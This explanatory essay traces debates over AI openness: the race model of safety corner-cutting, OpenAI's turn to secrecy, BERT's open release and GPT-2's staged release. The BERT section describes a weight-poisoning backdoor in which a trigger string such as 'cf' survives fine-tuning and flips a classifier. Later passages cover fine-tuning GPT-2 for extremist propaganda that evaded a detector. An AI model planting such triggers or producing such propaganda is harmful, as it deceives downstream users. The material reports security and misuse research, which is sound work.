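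Outside scrutiny was the best safety argument he found for openness. Developers can measure what their systems do well, but they get less objective feedback about safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about it. Outsiders can correct this bias if they have enough access. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers also disagreed about how open the field should be. She considered many people's fear of concentrated power justified.

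Bostrom judged a closer race to be harmful from the standpoint of anyone mainly concerned with preventing human extinction, though he called all his conclusions tentative. Someone who cares most about people alive today could reasonably prefer openness, because it might bring AI's benefits sooner and spread them more widely.

A laboratory could try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing early, when its discoveries will spread anyway, and keeping its results secret near the end of development. But Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't assure rivals that it will share the most valuable results later.

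### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled the danger of a close race mathematically. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

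A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity: at 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone, under three conditions: no team knows any capability, each knows only its own, or every team knows them all. The winner's safety level in each case, up to a maximum of 1, is

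$$s_{\text{none}}=\frac{\mu}{en},\qquad s_{\text{own}}=\frac{x}{en-e+1},\qquad s_{\text{all}}=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Here *x* is the winner's own capability and *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. The last formula comes from the runner-up's choice. To win, the runner-up must set its safety level below the leader's level, *s*, by *Δ*, which gives it an expected value of *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* is *Δ*/*e*, so if the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would be tempted to overtake it.

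Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.6, with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1. A wins in all three of the following cases, but the chance of disaster rises as the teams know more. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both set safety at 0.5, A wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own capability, A sets safety at 0.4 and B at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both teams know everything, A can set safety no higher than its lead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

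Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Which of the other two conditions is worse depends on the race. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. This is unlikely when ability matters a great deal (a large *μ*). When teams know everyone's capabilities, even a strong leader will take risks if the runner-up is close behind. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but when *μ* is large and teams know only their own capabilities,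 adding teams can reduce the danger by making a weak winner less likely.

### Testing the model's assumptions

All the teams in the model have the same values and want to avoid a disaster, yet they still cut safety. The danger therefore does not depend on one unusually careless developer, as it does on Dr. Amoral in Alexander's story.

Openness does not appear in the formulas either, so its effect depends on how one adds it. If A publishes its methods and its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety level with full information also halves, which is the kind of effect Bostrom worried about. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If sharing also halves enmity (*e*), A's safety level returns to 0.2. Whether openness helps depends on whether sharing reduces the lead proportionally more than it reduces enmity, which cannot be determined from the model.

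The highest risks in the table come from an enmity of 1, which is hard to believe if a disaster means human extinction, because few developers would consider a competitor's safe success equally bad. With *e* at 0.1 and all capabilities known, the risk falls from 67% to 10%, but it is still 39% when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. It cuts safety for a small chance of winning, and stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead.

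In the model, every precaution also slows a team down. In practice, customers want reliable products, and some work on making a system do what people intend also makes it more useful. The model has only one race, with no regulator and no chance to learn from smaller accidents, whereas companies now release one AI system after another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information and different levels of enmity. They do not estimate *μ* or *e* from real laboratories, so the percentages are useful for comparing conditions but not as forecasts.

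### OpenAI's change of position

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, who privately accepted part of it. In an email of 2 January 2016, quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if a hard takeoff came and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", the selfish motive that Bostrom would later describe. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024).

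OpenAI published this exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. Even so, the email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as temporary three weeks after the public pledge, although the founding statement included no warning of this.

The need for money soon became another reason for secrecy. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than it could raise as a non-profit, and it later set up a for-profit arm. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. It also promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to human-level AI first, typically meaning a better-than-even chance of success within two years, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In the race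 model, keeping this promise would mean fewer teams and less enmity. A year after the charter, OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse.

By March 2023 OpenAI was disclosing much less. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Sutskever why the company had changed its approach. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

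Sutskever's general argument was about safety, but he told Vincent that competition was the more pressing reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret. He said that nearly the whole company had worked for a long time to build the model, and that many others wanted to do the same. Schumpeter's followers would expect this motive, which would apply even to a harmless product. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected that people could not judge where GPT-4 was likely to fail without knowing its training data. Sutskever conceded that wider study would teach people more about such models, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for this purpose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but did not want companies to make such decisions alone.

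Less than two years later, after the success of DeepSeek's open-weight models, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). In *Our principles* (2026), Altman promises to resist the concentration of power and expects periods of collaboration with other laboratories, but he does not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that comes close to AGI first.

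## BERT, 2018: released weights as the starting point for other people's models

On 2 November 2018 Google announced the release of BERT, a language model that anyone could download and adapt to tasks such as answering questions or sorting film reviews by tone. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. An encoder turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in that context. Other software can use these numbers, but an encoder is of little use for writing text. Google also released the code for pre-training, but in *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) expected that most researchers would never need to run it, since they could start from Google's weights.

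### Learning from hidden words

Earlier models, such as OpenAI's first GPT, read from left to right. In "I accessed the bank account", such a model has to interpret "bank" from "I accessed the", before it reaches "account", which shows that this is not a riverbank. Google's researchers wanted BERT to use the words on both sides. They could not simply train it to predict each word from all the others, because BERT has many layers. After the first layer, the list of numbers representing each word also contains information about its neighbours, so later layers could identify the word being predicted from its neighbours' numbers.

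Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, got round this by hiding words. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the training program blanks out "hairy", and BERT gives each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Suppose it gives "hairy" 2%. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 3.9. Training reduces the error, which falls to 1.6 if the probability rises to 20%. In a longer sentence, such as "my dog is ___ and needs a haircut", BERT can also use the words after the gap. The program averages the error over all the words to be predicted:

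$$L=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln p(w_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

Here *M* is the set of chosen positions, *w_i* is the original token at position *i*, and *x̃* is the text after the program has altered it.

The program chose 15% of the tokens. It blanked out 80% of these, replaced 10% with a random token ("my dog is apple") and left 10% unchanged, and BERT had to predict the original token in every case. The text people later give to BERT contains no blanks, so training on blanks alone would have prepared it less well. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document, and was right 97 to 98% of the time.

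To measure the value of reading in both directions, the researchers trained a left-to-right version of the same size on the same text. It scored 77.8 out of 100 on a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, while an otherwise identical version that read in both directions and learned by predicting hidden words scored 87.9. Adding a component that read both ways on top of the left-to-right model raised its score only to 84.9.

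### One model, many tasks

BERT was pre-trained on 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Labelled examples were scarce, and Devlin and Chang noted that most datasets for a particular task had only a few thousand or a few hundred thousand. Developers could fine-tune BERT on a small labelled dataset, building on what it had already learned from the unlabelled text.

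Take a system that finds answers in a passage. The developer gives BERT the question "When did Google release Parsey McParseface?" together with the sentence "Google released Parsey McParseface in May 2016". The system has to mark "May" as the start of the answer and "2016" as its end. It calculates the probability that token *i* is the start as

$$P_{\text{start}}(i)=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

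*T_i* is BERT's list of numbers for token *i*. During fine-tuning, the system learns another list of the same length, *S*. To score token *i* as a possible start, the system calculates *S·T_i* by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It scores possible ends in the same way, using another learned list, *E*. It then chooses the start and end with the highest combined score, excluding pairs where the end comes before the start.

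In the larger of BERT's two original versions, the output layer, made up of *S* and *E*, contains only 2,048 numbers. The other 340 million weights start at the values Google released, and fine-tuning adjusts them too. To sort film reviews instead, a developer replaces the output layer and fine-tunes again from the same download.

At release, BERT set records on eleven tasks. Four of the results were:

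| Test | Earlier system | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (a set of language tasks) | 72.8 | 80.5 | not given |
| SQuAD 1.1 (finding answers in a passage) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 |

The 93.2 score came from combining seven fine-tuned copies, with extra training questions from another dataset. A single copy trained with the same extra data scored 91.8, still slightly above the human figure. The gains on small datasets were a stronger argument for sharing weights. One task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had only 2,500 training examples, and accuracy on it rose from 61.7% to 70.1%.

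### Four days against half an hour

Google pre-trained the smaller version, with 110 million weights, on four Cloud TPUs (rentable units of Google's own AI chips) and the larger version on 16. Each run took four days, so the larger model needed 1,536 TPU-hours. Fine-tuning BERT for SQuAD 1.1 took about 30 minutes on one Cloud TPU, roughly one three-thousandth as many TPU-hours. A developer without a TPU could do it in a few hours on a single graphics chip.

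If 100 laboratories each pre-trained their own model to build such a system, they would need more than 153,000 TPU-hours. If they all started from one shared model, they would need fewer than 1,600, including Google's original run. The real saving was larger, because these figures leave out the experiments Google ran before it settled on a design. But fine-tuning the larger model on small datasets sometimes failed, so the researchers repeated it several times and kept the best result.

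Some laboratories could save even more by running BERT over their text once, storing the lists of numbers it produced, and training small networks on them. When Devlin and colleagues tested this method on finding names in text, the best version scored only 0.3 points below full fine-tuning.

Jacob Devlin, BERT's lead author, later cited the open release as one reason for BERT's success. His slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, list well-documented code that did not depend on a larger codebase, examples that ran from start to finish, and good support for the first few months. Most of these made BERT easier to use. SyntaxNet had also come with weights and training code, but at least one group that built a service on it later recommended easier programs. Devlin was judging his own project and did not test his explanation, but the comparison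 with SyntaxNet supports it.

Google also stood to gain from the release. In its announcement, it recommended its Cloud TPUs and pointed beginners to Colab, its online programming service. In October 2019 the Google executive Pandu Nayak announced that BERT was helping to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In one of his examples, a query about a Brazilian traveller going to the USA, the older system had not accounted for the word "to" and returned a result for Americans visiting Brazil.

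### RoBERTa, specialist models and Hugging Face

Competitors could use BERT to improve their own models. In 2019 researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington built RoBERTa, which kept BERT's basic design but was trained for longer on more text, and performed better. They trained it from scratch, so they benefited more from Google's published method than from the released weights. A group led from Korea University made BioBERT by starting from BERT's weights and continuing the training on biomedical articles, so they did not have to train a model on ordinary English first.

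After its English models, Google released a Chinese model and multilingual ones. A model that covers many languages may perform worse on each than a model built for that language alone, a problem *BERTomelo* (2026) describes as the "curse of multilinguality". Researchers therefore built separate models for Turkish, Portuguese, French and other languages.

Companies also needed models that answered quickly. Devlin recommended distillation, which uses a large fine-tuned model's answers to millions of examples to train a model perhaps 50 times smaller. He thought this mostly solved the problem of running BERT in commercial services, although pre-training better models remained extremely expensive.

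BERT also helped to establish Hugging Face. The company's model-sharing site began in 2019 as a way to distribute BERT and GPT-2 in a format for PyTorch, an alternative to Google's TensorFlow, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Friedman (2026) calculated in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that by July 2026 Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to load such models, accounted for 55.4% of downloads among the site's 3,000 most popular models.

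### How much people still use it

In June 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page listed 41.8 million downloads over 30 days for bert-base-uncased, a version that ignores capital letters. The multilingual versions together had another 5.3 million.

Friedman explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including requests from automated systems, so the 41.8 million figure is not a number of users. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps loading old models without making meaningful use of them. To reduce this problem, they counted at most one download per user per day, and only downloads within a year of a model's creation. On that measure, bert-base-uncased still had 2.9% of all downloads from 2020 to 2025, level with the most popular model on the site.

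Text encoders have lost share to models that generate text. Among the most popular models, encoders fell from 76.8% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 32.8% in 2025. But many developers still want small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, not much more than the larger version of BERT, though a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. *moBERTo* (2026) reports that companies still use encoders for searching, sorting documents and finding names because they are fast and cheap to run.

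BERT's main successor is ModernBERT, which has versions with about 150 million and 350 million weights. Its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens, and it can read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512. moBERTo is a Portuguese model made by training ModernBERT on about 60 billion more tokens, 3% of the original amount. Its developers published the weights and data. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes ModernBERT's design as the usual basis for models of individual languages. mmBERT, a related multilingual model, covers more than 1,800 languages.

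### What researchers found inside

Because the weights were public, researchers could study what BERT had learned as well as how it scored. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University looked for grammar in the lists of numbers that BERT's layers produce. They found a simple mathematical transformation that placed words with a direct grammatical link close together. From the distances between words, they could recover about four fifths of the links in a sentence, ignoring their direction. Google had trained Parsey on sentences that linguists had analysed by hand, but BERT had picked up much of the same structure by predicting missing words.

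Hewitt and Manning needed the numbers BERT computed internally, and an API that returned only answers would not have provided them. In 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*, by Anna Rogers and two colleagues, surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT.

### Flaws that pass to later models

Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* page shows how BERT completes sentences about people's jobs. For "The man worked as a ___", the most likely completions are lawyer (4.8%), waiter (3.7%) and cop (3.6%). For a woman, they are nurse (16.9%), waitress (15.0%) and maid (5.6%). Another version of BERT includes "prostitute" among its top five jobs for a woman, according to Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations*. Both pages warn that fine-tuning does not remove the bias.

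The examples show bias in the original model, but not how much of it reaches a finished product. In 2022 Ryan Steed and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks, identifying occupations from biographies and detecting toxic comments. Reducing the model's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the final system fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the disparities that remained. A developer who starts with a biased model can therefore still do a good deal to make the result fairer, but cannot count on a less biased starting model to solve the problem.

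Someone can also plant a flaw deliberately. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, published in 2020, Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig altered BERT's weights so that rare strings such as "cf" would act as a trigger. They then fine-tuned the altered model as an unsuspecting user would. Adding the trigger to a film review switched the model's classification almost every time, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. An attacker would need some idea of the victim's task and would have to persuade the victim to download the altered copy, so official copies are much safer than those from unknown accounts.

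People who use a model several steps removed from the original may know little about where it came from, and warnings about the original can easily be lost along the way. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the ancestry of models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations. Derived models' descriptions were on average about half as long as those of their parents, and about 30% contained wording that marked them as automatically generated.

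A model can also reveal text from its training data. In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they had generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and checked 1,800 promising samples. They found 604 passages that the model had memorised, some with names and contact details. BERT is harder to exploit in this way because it does not readily write long passages. Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT on hospital notes with fake patient names added. Their simple attacks could not meaningfully recover which patient had which condition, but they warned that better attacks might succeed. Google's original BERT posed less of a privacy risk because it had learned from Wikipedia and books, but a hospital that released its own fine-tuned version would take a greater risk.

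Devlin and Chang's announcement does not mention any of these risks or discuss withholding the weights. The studies of planted triggers and recovered text came out later, so they could not have influenced the decision. Researchers already knew that language software could absorb stereotypes, but keeping BERT private would not have corrected them, and publication allowed outsiders to find them. Google's team did not write a description of the model, so Hugging Face wrote the one that warns users about bias. The most obvious reason for Google to see little danger was that BERT could fill in missing words and classify text but could not write a convincing news story, which GPT-2 could do three months later.

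## GPT-2, 2019: a model released in stages out of concern for misuse

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any opening text for a page or more. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth the size and withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to deceive or harass others. It released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model, while its staff and outside researchers looked for evidence of harm.

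### Why a text generator caused alarm

GPT-2 produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Parsey McParseface and BERT were useful for analysing existing text, whereas GPT-2 could produce a page of new prose.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make it cheaper. For example, after fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews, OpenAI could have it write a review with a chosen star rating and product category.

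GPT-2 was not reliable enough to run unsupervised. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit. It also made factual errors, sometimes writing about fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted a believable article had to throw away the bad drafts, which reduced the amount of work the model saved.

### Four releases in nine months

In a staged release, a developer first publishes smaller or restricted versions of a model, then uses what it learns to decide about the larger ones. OpenAI adopted the term in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and had called its decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

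| Date in 2019 | Weights | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, but researchers could experiment with a small one |
| May | 355 million | The risk was much lower than with the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | There was little evidence of misuse, people had found good uses for GPT-2, and research with partners had added to OpenAI's confidence |
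| 5 November | 1.5 billion | There was still no strong evidence of misuse, the text was only slightly more credible than before, and the weights would help researchers detect it |

OpenAI first listed the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters, then later corrected both figures. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) gives the date of the last release. Other developers had published larger models by that date, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that others could learn from a complete example of a staged release.

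Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) give the main account of the episode in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers at two of the four institutions that received early access to the larger versions. The standard agreement for such partners required a progress report every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

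Developers used the smaller versions immediately. Deep TabNine, a tool trained on about two million files of code, autocompleted programmers' code. Grammarly published research on correcting grammar with GPT-2, and others built text games, chatbots and an experimental system for answering medical questions.

### How credible people found the text

In the earlier of two sets of surveys, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article and picked the most readable continuations. About 66% of readers found the articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. In August, OpenAI quoted a wider gap from one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the *Times*.

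A person had chosen those samples, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study without human selection. They had each of the three larger versions write 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, then used a program to remove stray advertisements from the stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last two averages were too close to distinguish in this survey.

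Some readers noticed errors but still called a story credible because it sounded plausible, though one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two long nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but none said that a machine had written it.

OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two versions as a reason to publish the full model. This argument from marginal risk is sound but limited, because a developer that always compares a model with its own previous release can add a little risk with each release and never consider the total. The surveys also covered only one news topic and measured whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

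Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested propaganda more directly in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 and trained on news articles. A user could specify the headline, date and publication, and Grover wrote the article. The researchers had it rewrite articles from known propaganda sites, then asked three people to rate each of 100 originals and 100 rewrites. The originals averaged 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and the rewrites averaged 2.42. However, Grover's versions of ordinary news scored below articles by human journalists.

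### Detecting it automatically

OpenAI's simplest detector counted words and pairs of words. Half of the test texts came from GPT-2, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The detector was right 88% of the time with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% with the largest. These figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. This restriction makes the text harder for people to recognise as artificial because it avoids strange words, but it leaves statistical traces that software can find.

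A better detector, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, identified about 95% of the full model's output. It needed roughly 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy, so many social media posts would be too short for it to classify that reliably. Fine-tuning GPT-2 could also make its output harder to detect. The accuracy of one detection method, which relied on the original model's probabilities, fell from about 84% to 76% when the text came from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

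Even 95% accuracy is too low for a large website. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other evidence, such as how fast an account posts.

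### Extremist text and the search for misuse

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected writings from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then generated about 50 texts per copy from the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and several dozen more with no opening.

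The researchers had no direct measure of ideology, so they compared distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic. Each copy picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and the texts fell into clear groups. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam, apparently because one of its sources had described such arguments in order to refute them.

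The fine-tuned copies also got past Grover's detector most of the time in a small test. Since the detector almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, the researchers thought an account would be suspicious if the detector flagged even 1 or 2% of its posts. This reasoning holds only if the false alarm rate is well below 1%.

The study shows that fine-tuning can produce propaganda in a chosen style. It does not measure uplift, because the researchers did not compare the fine-tuned copies with a propagandist writing or copying texts by hand, and had not yet tested the generated texts on readers.

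OpenAI meanwhile watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and that there were a few explicit plans, but they found no code or documentation for carrying them out. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments do not plan their work on public forums. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

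This monitoring missed one large trial. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme and submitted them through a federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments received. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. In his survey, people did no better than guessing when asked to tell the fake comments from real ones. Weiss was doing research, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

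### Publicity, secrecy and two master's students

Many language researchers disliked the February announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back only to attract attention. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which led to a wave of same-day stories about an AI too dangerous to release. As OpenAI itself said, GPT-2 was a larger version of an existing design. It could still have been dangerous, since a familiar design can become useful to criminals when it gets better.

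In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang of Stanford University called on OpenAI to publish the model. The newsletter Dynamically Typed supported him in *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?*, arguing that publication would let artists and pranksters teach the public what such models could do, while secrecy would leave the models to governments and large organisations. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

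Secrecy also made the research harder to check. OpenAI did not publish its training code or, at first, any of its data. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues say they adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, and got results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They had tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud prices, although Google provided the computing.

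Their dataset has lasted longer than their model. In 2023 people were still downloading the dataset almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a model of this size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum* he reports that his model was much weaker than the original, but says releasing it would still have undermined his argument for caution.

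OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and in its final report it accepted that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated person. The smallest version has since become much easier to reproduce. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how to train it from scratch on eight rented chips.

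### Grover's case for releasing the generator

The Grover team argued that publishing a generator makes people safer, because the generator is also the best tool for detecting its own output. They trained several detectors on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 written by Grover. Grover was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best of the other models. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the detector was a smaller version of Grover than the one that wrote the articles.

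The likely explanation is that Grover samples each token only from the most probable ones, which together make up, say, 96% of the probability. A person writes under no such limit. If each token of human text has a 96% chance of falling within Grover's set, the chance that all 500 tokens of an article do so is 0.96^500, or about one in 730 million. An article whose tokens all fall within the set was therefore almost certainly written by a machine, but a detector can use this only if it can estimate roughly which tokens the set contains at each step. A second copy of Grover can do so because it has learned nearly the same probabilities, while BERT has learned different ones.

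In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, lead researcher Rowan Zellers added that Grover needed too much human guidance to do serious damage, and that a determined opponent could train a bigger model. The largest version had cost about $25,000 to train by the team's original estimate, or $35,000 by Zellers's. He criticised OpenAI for letting journalists try its best model while researchers got a weaker one. His team also held back its largest version at first, sharing it with more than 30 research groups that applied, but published the weights once other large models were available.

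Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also helps attackers and that no detector is perfect. Their results also weakened the claim that defenders need the generator. RoBERTa, a model that cannot easily write articles, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did. It had to be trained on samples of that text, but OpenAI had published about 250,000 for each version and setting without releasing the larger models' weights. Samples are less useful against someone who fine-tunes the model, because defenders then need to fine-tune copies themselves to know what to expect.

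### What nine months could show

For the first six months, only a few organisations had a model as large as the full GPT-2, so the lack of observed misuse in that period is evidence about the smaller versions. In August, the Brown students published a full-size model that anyone could use. That left less than three months to watch for problems before OpenAI's final release. It is unclear from this whether the delay prevented any harm or the full model would have caused none anyway.

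The delay produced useful research. By November, OpenAI had survey results, detectors and a study of extremist text that it had lacked in February. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of the staged release as buying time. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

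Staged release fails if the withheld weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers still used staged release in 2026, though often to widen access to a closed model.

### Persuasion and detection by 2026

In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published a survey experiment with more than 8,000 Americans that measured persuasion, which Kreps and McCain had not. About 24% of those who had read nothing on a subject agreed with a propagandist's claim about it, compared with 47% of those who had read real propaganda and 44% of those who had read an article written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

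Models can also persuade people through conversation. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 on political conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With this training, an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion weights was as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

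Morgan Wack and colleagues found in 2025 that a propaganda site with links to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using an OpenAI model. Readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The model was closed, but OpenAI's control over access had not prevented the misuse. Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

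Detection has improved unevenly. OpenAI's January 2023 detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes, even on text that other software had disguised. A free detector based on RoBERTa did far worse. People chatting with a machine have less evidence to judge by. In five-minute text conversations organised by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

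### GPT-3 and the move to an API

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In OpenAI's test, people distinguished its short news articles from real ones with 52% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it kept GPT-3's private and in June opened an API to selected customers.

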